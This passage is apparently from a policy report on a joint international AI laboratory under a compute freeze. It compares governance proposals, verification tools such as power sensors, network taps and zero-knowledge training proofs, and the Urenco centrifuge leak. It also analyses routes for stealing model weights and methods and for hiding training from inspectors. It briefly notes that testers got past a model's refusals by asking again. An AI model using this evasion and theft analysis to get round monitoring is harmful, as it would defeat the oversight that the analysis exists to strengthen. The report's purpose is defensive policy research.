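*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes a laboratory without the United States or China. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Countries with strong research but too few chips would pool their computers, researchers and data at a few core sites, so that they depend less on foreign AI and have more influence over international rules. The founders would decide later whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or publish them.

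Such a group might be able to train a model large enough to matter. The European Union plans five "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, one site could perform 10^27 FLOP in under ten months. A laboratory owned by neither rival could also license the same model to both. But the chips would come mostly from American companies, so the United States could cut off the supply, and Abecassis and colleagues want the laboratory partly as a counterweight to both powers.

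| | MAGIC | Belfield | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train the largest models | MAGIC alone | The allied project, through first call on chips | The project's contractors, and others with permission | The members jointly, with no limit on anyone else |
| Who decides | Not settled | The US government, after consulting allies | Members, in proportion to investment | Not settled |
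| Who holds the weights | MAGIC | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies | The founders, each with an encrypted part | Founders to choose |
| Who may use the model | Members share the benefits after a safety review | Users in member countries | Members, and others that keep to the rules | Members |
| What happens when a member leaves | Not settled | Allies may withdraw, on unstated terms | Not settled | Not settled |

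### Why both rivals have to be inside

Only MAGIC combines a binding cap with a laboratory that both the United States and China would join from the start. A laboratory that lacks either country can't reset the frontier for both. Suppose the United States and its allies trained a model with 10^27 FLOP while a freeze limited China to 10^26. A covert Chinese model would be worth having even if it were weaker than the allied one, because it would still be better than anything China could lawfully train. China would have more reason to cheat than before, and could fairly regard the allied model itself as a violation.

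Letting China use the model would help somewhat. Forethought's proposal would give any outside country that kept to the rules cheap, restricted remote access and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. But the United States would have great influence over whether that access continued. A Chinese government that expected to lose access in a crisis would still want its own model.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did Intelsat no harm. Intelsat's success is less encouraging for a joint AI laboratory, because a competing laboratory of any size would break a freeze.

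A workable design would therefore probably combine MAGIC's cap with Forethought's detailed rules on votes and custody, and give the United States and China equal power over major decisions. Equal power would be fairer to China, but it would also make those decisions much easier to block.

### What the members would have to bargain over

An international laboratory would have to decide whose training methods to use. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, discussed this problem in a personal essay in March 2026. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that has no AI project of its own. Between rival states, some of the reviewers may work for the other side and could pass whatever they learn directly to a covert project. The leading country would in effect have to give up its lead in methods.

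The estimate that a hidden site would need 1.2 to 1.9 years to match a model of 10^27 FLOP assumes that the site already has the consortium's methods. If its owner were a year behind, the wait would be 2.2 to 2.9 years, so sharing the methods would let the site catch up a year sooner.

The consortium could avoid this by using older methods that every member already knows. With methods a year out of date, it would need three to six times the computation, so a run that would otherwise take 79,000 H100s for a year would take about 240,000 to 470,000. That is at most 2.3% of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, which seems tolerable for the first joint model. But the other members would have to accept that the leading country would keep its better methods to itself, and that any covert project it ran would have a year's advantage over anyone else's.

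Countries that are behind in AI gain more than the leaders in either case, because they get to use a model they couldn't have trained. Forethought's draft compensates the United States with a majority of the votes and a matching share of the profits, and American allies also contribute money, researchers and chipmaking machines. China could hardly agree to an American majority. The main thing it could offer in return is a verified limit on its own training, which an American government would value highly if it feared losing its lead, but very little otherwise.

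Members would also have to agree on where to put the data centres. Belfield would put them all in the United States, and Forethought would put half there. Singapore is more neutral, but a small host may be unable to stop a larger power from seizing them. If the United States seized a data centre, the computing power would add little to what it already has, but the model weights and methods inside would be worth much more. Carlsmith mentions the opposite approach, also part of Plan A, of building data centres where the other side could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed.

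Forethought's draft would protect the weights by splitting them into encrypted parts, one for each of the nine founders, if that proves technically possible. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts. If one country left with its part, it couldn't use the model, and the other eight could carry on. If four left together, neither they nor the remaining five could reassemble it. Splitting protects the model only while it is stored, because someone has to decrypt it to run it, and the host might copy it then. All the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, but these wouldn't stop a copy that had already been moved elsewhere.

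The rules for leaving are harder to get right when there are only two main parties. If each could keep a copy of the joint model, neither would lose much by leaving. If the weights became unusable as soon as either left, both would fall back on older models. A government with a covert project would then have an advantage, so this rule would make leaving most attractive to a party that had cheated.

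### Who decides that a larger model is necessary

To stay ahead by size alone, the consortium would need to scale up tenfold every 1.3 to 2.1 years, depending on how fast training methods improve. That pace of improvement is so uncertain that whoever estimates it has considerable freedom in setting the timetable.

Under Miotti and Wasil's plan, an international laboratory called MAGIC would control the joint model. MAGIC would set the compute cap for everyone else but be exempt from it, and a finding that methods were improving quickly would justify both a lower cap and a larger laboratory. Its staff would also have professional reasons to want a bigger model. In Forethought's version, shareholders would have a reason to want one too, because they would earn profits from it.

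A member with a covert project could be biased the other way, voting against every enlargement because it would benefit from delay. It could say that the larger model might be unsafe, and other members would find it hard to tell this from honest caution. A rule like Intelsat's 60-day limit would stop one member from delaying indefinitely, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule that lets the other go ahead alone.

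*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests checks for a project run by the US government, and a joint laboratory could copy them. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse any new model. A separate team that didn't manage the risks would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. Technical staff would have to report on the model's abilities whenever effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation, grew by a set factor. If the factor were two, the strictest any leading company had adopted, a tenfold increase in effective compute would trigger three reports.

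A joint laboratory could also leave the estimate of progress to inspectors who did not help build the model. They would have less reason to exaggerate but might know less. The consultants of 1946 warned that inspectors who do no research fall behind.

### One lawful developer

Carlsmith considers the risk of concentrating power one of the most serious objections to international restraint. Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft it didn't build. Rival states have no neutral regulator above them, so the power to approve AI tends to end up with whoever is developing it. Belfield acknowledges the same danger and expects the allied project to reduce the number of frontier developers from perhaps four to perhaps one.

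A freeze makes the problem worse over time, because whoever controls the joint model gains power with each enlargement. If the limit for everyone else stays at 10^26 FLOP, the joint model uses ten times that much computation after the first enlargement and a hundred times that much after the second.

Shared vetoes are the most direct safeguard against one member taking over. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic key, though engineers would first have to develop these chips. Together with split custody of the weights, such vetoes would make a takeover hard, but they wouldn't protect other countries from the members acting together. In Forethought's draft, the nine founders could outvote the rest of the world. Forethought argues, however, that several democracies would watch one another and are less likely to slide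 into dictatorship than one country alone.

Broad access would spread the benefits further. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model from others. However, the model's owners can still revoke remote access, and handing out the weights would make them easier to steal.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness about decisions, and giving the institutions an expiry date. An expiry date fits a freeze badly, because hidden sites would start catching up as soon as the laboratory closed. A date for renegotiating the votes would be safer. Intelsat's members set one, and the definitive agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, while a lead in AI might grow. Forethought's draft postpones the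 final terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, and by then the other members might have no bargaining power left.

Power would also be concentrated without a joint laboratory, since a few American companies already control much of the world's AI computing. Carlsmith adds that slower development could give governments time to build better checks. The objection about concentrated power is weakest when the joint model is only slightly ahead and all the parties can use it. It becomes much stronger once the model has been enlarged several times, or if one government can make the decisions alone.

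The consortium could keep the gap from widening by raising everyone else's limit one step behind its own. If it moved to 10^28 FLOP, for example, companies could train up to 10^27. More data centres would then be running very large training jobs, and inspectors would have to check what each was doing.

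## Checking declared data centres and the joint training run

Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody trains a model above the limit in ordinary declared data centres. At the consortium's own declared sites, they would have to confirm that the joint training run keeps to the data, methods and amount of computation the members agreed on.

Checking the consortium may be easier than checking what countries compute in their own data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of AI agreement by how well governments could verify them. They thought the members of a joint project could already tell whether it was misusing what they had contributed, because shared institutions normally show their members what they are doing. They rated rules about what a country computes in its own data centres as unverifiable in 2025, but expected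 five years of serious effort to change that. That effort had only just begun by August 2026, when IFP, an American think tank, reported that none of the technology was mature and that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it.

### What inspectors could use

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology and are readier for use than the technical tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them as three of six possible layers of verification, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

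| Tool | What it could show | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which program and data each chip used | Confidential Computing on recent chips such as the H100 | Protection against a government that owns the chips |
| Taps on network cables | Whether the traffic between machines fits the declared work | Commercial taps | Taps that both sides trust, and software to interpret the traffic |
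| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training, and how much work they do | Tests on one chip and in simulations | Tests in a working data centre, and tamper-proof housings |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared work gives the claimed results | Published methods | A small data centre that both sides trust, and tests for faked records |

Confidential Computing lets a chip process data that its operator can't read, and then sign a statement of which program it ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test a model confidentially. But Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. According to both reports, separate devices face fewer obstacles. Inspectors could add them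 to existing data centres, and Harack and colleagues think governments might design and install them within months.

Sensors have made the most progress since then. Chips in a training run alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls with this rhythm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23 hours of current. A program trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson had tried to disguise it. However, the model being trained had only 168 million parameters, and the method depends on trustworthy recordings of permitted work.

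The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

A single meter for the whole building would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of the training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But all the data came from a simulation, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter.

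Neither test measured the size of a training run, which matters because a freeze still allows training below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use power consumption to estimate how much work the chips did, then check that the declared work matches. These estimates are imprecise, and in a data centre with a million H100s, an error of 1% could conceal the work of 10,000 chips, enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in under a year. A joint model of 10^27 FLOP would take about 79,000 chips, so inspectors looking for a run of that size could tolerate an error of almost 8%. Raising the frontier therefore makes these checks easier, as well as making hidden sites easier to find.

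Repeating some of the work would give stronger evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's June 2026 draft for MIRI, sketches how rivals could do this without trusting each other's chips. Taps on the network cables turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that don't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. The inspectors receive the hashes while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed on-site facility. There, computers belonging to each side repeat the calculation and compare answers, and only the verdict leaves the facility.

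Random checks are efficient because a government cheating in secret has to avoid being caught even once. If a violation affects 1% of the records, 500 random checks have a 99.3% chance of finding part of it. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. But a faulty chip can produce the same mismatch as a lie, so governments would need an agreed way to tell the two apart before accusing anyone.

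Human assessors may have to settle the doubtful cases. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which both sides would build and guard, where an assessor could examine secret material and send out only a yes or a no. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues suggest that they might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for some years afterwards.

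### Units too small to train in

Inspectors could spend less effort checking what chips are doing if a data centre's layout made large training runs impractical. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026), from Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification, describes a design meant to do this for data centres that only run finished models.

Lucid would group the machines into pods, each just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. Its example is a model the size of Claude Fable, which it estimates has 6 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, the parameters take up 6 terabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips has 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for the weights and the working data of many conversations, so each pod would be one rack.

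Each pod could send and receive at most one gigabit of data a second in each direction. Lucid calculates that this is at least twice what the heaviest lawful use needs, because serving a model mostly means moving text and images in and out. Training across pods would require exchanging far more data. A router would also send every request to a random pod in a group of at least 100, so that pods couldn't choose which others received their data. Inspectors would never have to see the weights or read users' conversations.

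Training a model with 60 trillion parameters on these pods would take much more memory than serving it, because the chips would also have to store how each parameter is changing. Lucid allows 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 480 to 960 terabytes in all. Even at the lower figure, one copy of the model would span 36 pods. Each token (a short piece of text) would have to pass through all 36 and back, crossing between pods 70 times, with about 32.8 kilobytes sent at each crossing.

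With no restrictions, the chips could process 12,000 tokens a second for every pod in the chain. To keep up that pace, each pod would have to receive

12,000 × 70 × 32.8 kilobytes ≈ 27.5 gigabytes a second

One gigabit is 0.125 gigabytes, so the limit alone would make training about 220 times slower. The random router would slow it further, because only one delivery in 36 would reach a pod that could use it. Together, the two restrictions would slow training almost 8,000-fold.

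Lucid also considered training methods that suit the restrictions better. Its central estimates for these are 1,000 to 10,000 times the normal chip-time. Its lower bound, which settles doubtful points in the violator's favour, is 350 times. Near that lower bound, a run of 10^27 FLOP that normally takes 32,000 chips three months would take 720,000 chips about four years. The penalty could fall to about 140 times if researchers perfected two techniques that nobody has shown to work at this scale.

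These figures come from a design that Lucid has not built or had anyone try to defeat, and Claude, an AI research tool, produced the estimates. Lucid also has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, the basic arithmetic is easy to check, and even a penalty several times smaller than the lower bound would discourage most violators.

The design would inconvenience lawful users. Pods could only answer requests, so developers would have to move web searches and other tools to separate machines, and do their training and experiments elsewhere. The design also leaves some training unchecked, since Lucid doesn't claim to prevent fine-tuning or the training of a model small enough to fit inside one pod.

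### What a larger joint model does to the units

The size of model a pod can train depends on the size of model it has to serve. Lucid hasn't worked out how a joint model would change its design, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The table is based on the assumptions that a pod's memory grows in proportion to the largest permitted model, and that training a model of today's size (6 trillion parameters) takes 48 to 96 terabytes of memory.

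| Largest permitted model | Chips in one pod | Memory in one pod | Pods needed to train a 6-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion parameters | 72 | 13.5 terabytes | 4 to 8 |
| 19 trillion parameters | about 230 | about 43 terabytes | 2 to 3 |
| 60 trillion parameters | 720 | 135 terabytes | 1 |

If members wanted to run a joint model with 60 trillion parameters in their own data centres, every pod would be large enough to train a model of the old frontier size. The training run could stay inside one pod, so the bandwidth limit and the random router wouldn't slow it down. On Lucid's assumptions about chip speed, a pod's 720 chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take nine or ten months to do the same, so each of the many pods in a large data centre would be nearly as useful to a violator as the hidden site.

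A model trained this way would be weaker than the joint model at first, but a tenfold lead in computation lasts only 1.3 to 2.1 years.

The consortium could limit the problem by making the joint model smaller and training it on more data. If it split a tenfold increase in computation equally between model size and data, the model would have about 19 trillion parameters instead of 60 trillion. A pod would then have slightly too little memory to train a model of today's size. That leaves almost no margin, and a second tenfold increase would eliminate it.

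Serving the joint model only from consortium sites would avoid the problem, since everyone else could keep pods of 72 chips. But the members' own data centres, which hold most of the world's AI chips, couldn't run the best model. Members would have to share whatever capacity the consortium had, but the joint model deters cheating only if they can count on using it.

It may be better to allow the larger pods and put sensors on them. A pod that only serves models should never train anything, so a sensor there would only have to recognise training, not measure the size of a training run. Kimpson's probe recognised training on one chip. Lucid presents its design as a first step towards re-running samples of work, which could also cover training inside a pod.

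### Proving what the joint run did

Training is lawful at the consortium's sites, but the members need to know that the run is the one they agreed to. Engineers from every member country could work on it together and read the code. That becomes difficult if the leading country wants to contribute training methods without revealing them.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes applying this to a whole training run. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, starting weights and training data, along with a ceiling on total FLOP. The chips then hash their intermediate results at every step, while an inspector's network tap independently hashes the data passing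 between machines.

The inspector can pick any step and demand a proof. The developer repeats that step and proves that the numbers match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is correct. The inspector checks only a random sample of the numbers in each result. If the sample contains 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the result is about one in 10^20. Each proof also includes a running total of the FLOP used so far, and the proof fails if that total exceeds the ceiling.

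Members would learn that the run had followed the published plan and stayed under its limit. They wouldn't see the design, the weights or the data, although they could work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size. Because the proofs link the starting weights to the final ones, members who received the weights could check that the consortium hadn't given them a weaker model. Members who used the model remotely would need further proof that its answers came from those weights. The largest existing system for producing such proofs handles models with 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes for a single pass.

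Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can reproduce every result exactly. Earlier, Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and Harack and colleagues considered the technique impractical at scale. The new proposal is cheaper mainly because the proof checks samples of a calculation that the chips have already done, instead of repeating all of it.

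Much of this remains unproven. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. Nobody has yet done this for a full language model in the number format that AI chips use, and if it turned out to be impossible, the method would need a new design.

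Even a working version would not yet suit a joint run. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (Lucid assumes that Claude Fable is one). A consortium with sites in several countries would probably need all three. The proof would cover only the declared run, so inspectors would still have to measure power use to check that the remaining chips weren't training something else.

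If the 36-month estimate is right, the first proof of concept will arrive in mid-2029. A consortium that wanted to train a model sooner could use older methods and let members read the code, or re-run samples of the work in a neutral data centre. Re-running could keep the code secret, but both sides would first have to trust the facility.

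## How the joint model could spread, and the precedent of Urenco

Even if inspectors can confirm that a training run kept to the agreement, the finished model could still leak. The closest precedent is Urenco, a uranium-enrichment consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. Urenco uses gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the three governments agreed from the start to keep the designs secret. A metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor took the designs to Pakistan within six years.

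### How the centrifuge designs got out

Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, an engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He returned many times with his employers' consent, although he had no official clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Late that year the Dutch partner had him translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and for 16 days he could read them unsupervised. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

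The consortium's rules should have prevented this. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told Parliament (Hansard, 1979) that citizens of other countries could see confidential information only if a joint committee of the three governments agreed. Nobody asked the committee about Khan. The treaty left each country to enforce the rules at home, and in the Netherlands two ministries shared the job. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by the Dutch parliament's intelligence committee, says that the economics ministry classed Khan's post as low in sensitivity, so the security service made only a simple administrative check.

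The security service investigated Khan again in 1975 because of his unusual interest in the project, but couldn't establish that he had obtained anything vital. That October he was taken off enrichment work. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) accepts that Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, telephoned the parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. It is unclear whether Veerman named Khan. He did not give managers and a security officer a detailed account until September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, and the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his reports were part of the reason.

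The Dutch authorities didn't tell their partners for years. Meanwhile, from August 1975, Pakistan was buying parts from Urenco's suppliers. Britain didn't require export licences for inverters, which control centrifuge motors, until November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had called the debate, argued that an earlier warning might have led Britain to impose those controls sooner.

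In 1980 the Dutch government published a version of the official inquiry's report, which said investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on. The full text, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), stayed secret for 26 years. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), an archive on Dutch nuclear history, the full report concluded that Khan had been able to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

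### Where the designs went and what Urenco changed

Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Khan then started selling centrifuge equipment. Laufer reports that Iran received more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies by 1995. From 1997, Libya got 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and it later ordered parts for 10,000 of a faster type. North Korea was probably a customer too, though the details are uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported in 2004 that international inspectors had found equipment based on Urenco's designs in both Iran and Libya.

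Urenco reviewed its security in 1979 at the three governments' request. Their joint committee judged the existing rules "in principle adequate" and focused on making countries follow them. It tightened monitoring and told each country's security authorities to report regularly on the results. The leak did Urenco little lasting commercial harm. By 2012 the company had nearly 30% of the world enrichment market (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

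An AI consortium that left security to its members would have the same weakness, because a careless subcontractor in one country could expose every member's contributions. The consortium could reduce this risk by running its own security service, with the right to inspect every contractor and a duty to report breaches to all members immediately.

However, Khan stole designs, and Pakistan still needed more than two years to enrich any uranium and about a decade to accumulate enough for a bomb. Someone who steals a finished AI model can use it without a comparable delay.

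### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares stealing a model's weights with stealing the methods used to make it. A thief who has the weights can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research. The weights may also reveal some of those methods.

A joint model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times Lucid's estimate for Claude Fable, would take up 60 terabytes at one byte per parameter. About 320 of the chips in Lucid's racks could hold it, or 720 with Lucid's allowance for users' conversations.

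A covert project might have only older hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the project would need 750 of them to hold the stolen weights alone, or about 1,700 with the same room for conversations. Those 1,700 chips would draw roughly 1.7 megawatts, and they would be far below the detection floor of 10,000 H100s.

Training an equivalent model from scratch would occupy about 79,000 H100s for a year, assuming it took 10^27 FLOP. The thief therefore needs about 2% as many chips and doesn't have to wait 1.2 to 1.9 years for better methods. After the theft, the larger training run no longer holds that thief back.

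A government that already has access to the joint model gains less from stealing it, because the copy is no better than what everyone else is using. But it can run the copy without being monitored, remove its restrictions, and keep it if the agreement collapses. It can also train the copy further. Each year, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could use 13% as much computation for this as the consortium used for the original training run. A government or criminal group outside the agreement would gain the most, since it has no lawful access to the model.

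A smaller model would be even easier for a thief to run. The version with 19 trillion parameters would need about 530 H100s. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would help prevent this, because 16 H100s have only about 1.3 terabytes of memory.

### Distillation through ordinary access

A user who can't steal the weights can still distil the model by training another model on its answers, which takes a much smaller training run than the original.

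Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which did about as well as leading American models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computation and budget. They attribute this partly to better methods, including distillation, but don't estimate how much distillation contributed. DeepSeek's published cost left out earlier experiments, and outside analysts put its total hardware spending well above $500 million.

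Models whose weights anyone can download give a broader indication of how fast abilities spread. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. One of the two, GLM-5.2, matched the best models released four months before it on 70 short hacking tasks, and a model released almost seven months before it on longer simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

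The gap may not stay that small. The Institute warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The result also doesn't show how the Chinese developers caught up. They could have used distillation, their own research or published methods.

Those developers could train openly on large clusters. A covert project has to hide and may have trouble collecting enough answers, so it would probably need longer than the six to nine months calculated earlier from MIRI's catch-up rates.

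Publishing the joint model's weights would remove even this delay, and safety training would offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the Institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

### Leaked methods and departing staff

A training method is often much easier to steal than a model, because a model stored in a 60-terabyte file can't leak through conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, some of whom said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

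Methods also stay useful for longer. Anyone who learned early about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful, could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. But they would have had to train a model before they could run one.

A covert project would therefore still need chips after a leak, and the earlier waiting times already assume that it knows the consortium's methods. But if the consortium later invented a method ten times more efficient, and the method leaked before the consortium could use it, a site with 10,000 H100s could match the existing joint model in nine or ten months.

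Departing employees can describe a method, and they also know which experiments failed, how to fix a training run that goes wrong, and whom to hire. Khan brought Pakistan blueprints and a list of suppliers, and the list may have been as valuable as the blueprints to a country with little industry. An employee who left an AI consortium could save a covert project months of failed experiments, but the project would still need to get chips.

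The table assumes a joint model with 60 trillion parameters that took 10^27 FLOP to train.

| Route | What the recipient gains | Computation still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The joint model itself | About 1,700 H100s to run it |
| Distillation | A cheaper model with many of the same abilities | A smaller training run, possible at a hidden site after six to nine months at MIRI's rates |
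| Leaked methods | The ability to train as efficiently as the consortium | About 79,000 H100s for a year |
| Departing staff | Methods and practical experience | The same, with fewer failed experiments |

A covert project could also combine these routes. With stolen weights and a former employee who knew how to continue the training, it might surpass the joint model rather than just match it.

### How well the consortium could guard its weights

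The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the report, the RAND team identified 38 distinct attack methods and defined five levels of protection. Level 1 stops amateurs, and Level 3 should hold against organised criminals and disloyal employees. A joint model would need Level 5, which is for a developer that has become a top target of a state's hackers.

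A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between security levels 2 and 3, so companies were probably well short of level 5 at the time. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in 2026, describes defences that might plausibly stop the most capable states, but a written standard is only a first step towards a data centre that meets it.

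Attackers have improved since RAND drew up its levels. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, that the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

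The result means that skilled hacking no longer requires many skilled people, but it doesn't show that these models could steal a joint model, since a vault for weights should be much harder to enter than a simulated company. A thief who had already stolen one strong model could remove its safeguards and use it to attack the consortium again. The consortium could use its own model to look for weaknesses first, and would have far more chips to run it on.

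The file's size helps defenders somewhat. Copying 60 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second, Lucid's limit for a pod, would take five and a half days, which would give monitors time to notice unless the thief had disabled them. But an employee could carry the file out on a few hard disks.

Methods are harder to guard because they exist in documents, code and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal them. Their experts thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless or disloyal staff. The main defence is to let each person know only part of the work, and the highest security levels also restrict researchers' travel and communications. These limits conflict with having engineers from every member country read the training code to check it. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually ease the conflict, but the consortium would have to manage without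 them at first.

### Fewer copies, one site and limited access

Each data centre that runs the joint model has to hold its weights, so every additional site gives thieves another target. The consortium could keep the weights at one site, with protection that would be too expensive to repeat at dozens of sites, and members would use the model remotely.

Distillation would be harder if the consortium hosted the model itself. It could limit how many answers each user received, look for suspicious patterns of questions and withhold the model's written reasoning. If members ran the model in their own data centres, they could collect as many answers as they liked. Even with central hosting, it would be hard to detect a government that spread its questions over thousands of ordinary users.

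But a single site would have to serve everyone, and its host could seize it or cut off a rival's access. The consortium might reduce that danger by using two or three sites in different countries, which would be much easier to protect than a copy in every member's data centres. The sites would need enough chips to serve all the members, so much of the world's computing power might have to move there.

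The consortium could also leave dangerous material out of the training data to make a stolen copy less useful for building weapons. A study listed by the AI Security Institute in October 2026 found that this worked for openly released protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it. As with the denatured uranium of 1946, the consortium would be unwise to count on much more than a delay.

### One joint laboratory or several national ones

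Without a consortium, each major power would probably guard its own frontier model, and a thief could choose the least secure. If five national laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. A single joint laboratory would be safer if its own yearly risk were below that. These numbers are illustrative, and a joint laboratory's risk could be several times a national one's, because it would employ people from rival states and attract more attackers.

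A theft from the joint laboratory could also do more damage, because the laboratory would hold the strongest model. But consortium members could already use that model, so they would have less reason to steal it than a government has to steal a better model from a rival. A member's main motive for theft would be to prepare for losing access, which is another reason to make access hard to revoke.

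The Urenco precedent suggests that methods would spread less from separate laboratories than from a joint one. Khan saw the German centrifuge designs because the Dutch partner needed them translated into Dutch. If the two countries had worked separately, he would probably have got only what the Dutch knew.

Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, to one of the German designs, but Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, cites reports that connect the P-1 to a Dutch design called the 4-M. If those reports are right, the same design could still have leaked from a purely Dutch programme. Laufer traces the faster P-2, which Khan later sold to Libya, to the other German design.

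An AI consortium could avoid much of this problem by using older methods that every member already has and accepting the larger training run they require. A leak of those methods would then teach the members little, though an outsider could still learn from it. The consortium could concentrate its security on the weights, where a single theft would do the most harm.

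## The 2026 proposals for stepwise limits, and whether governments would take part

A consortium that kept its weights safe would still have to decide when to train the next, larger model. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies made three proposals for slowing frontier AI development or advancing it in agreed steps. None includes a joint training run, but a joint model would raise the same questions about who approves each step and on what evidence.

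### Who would approve a step

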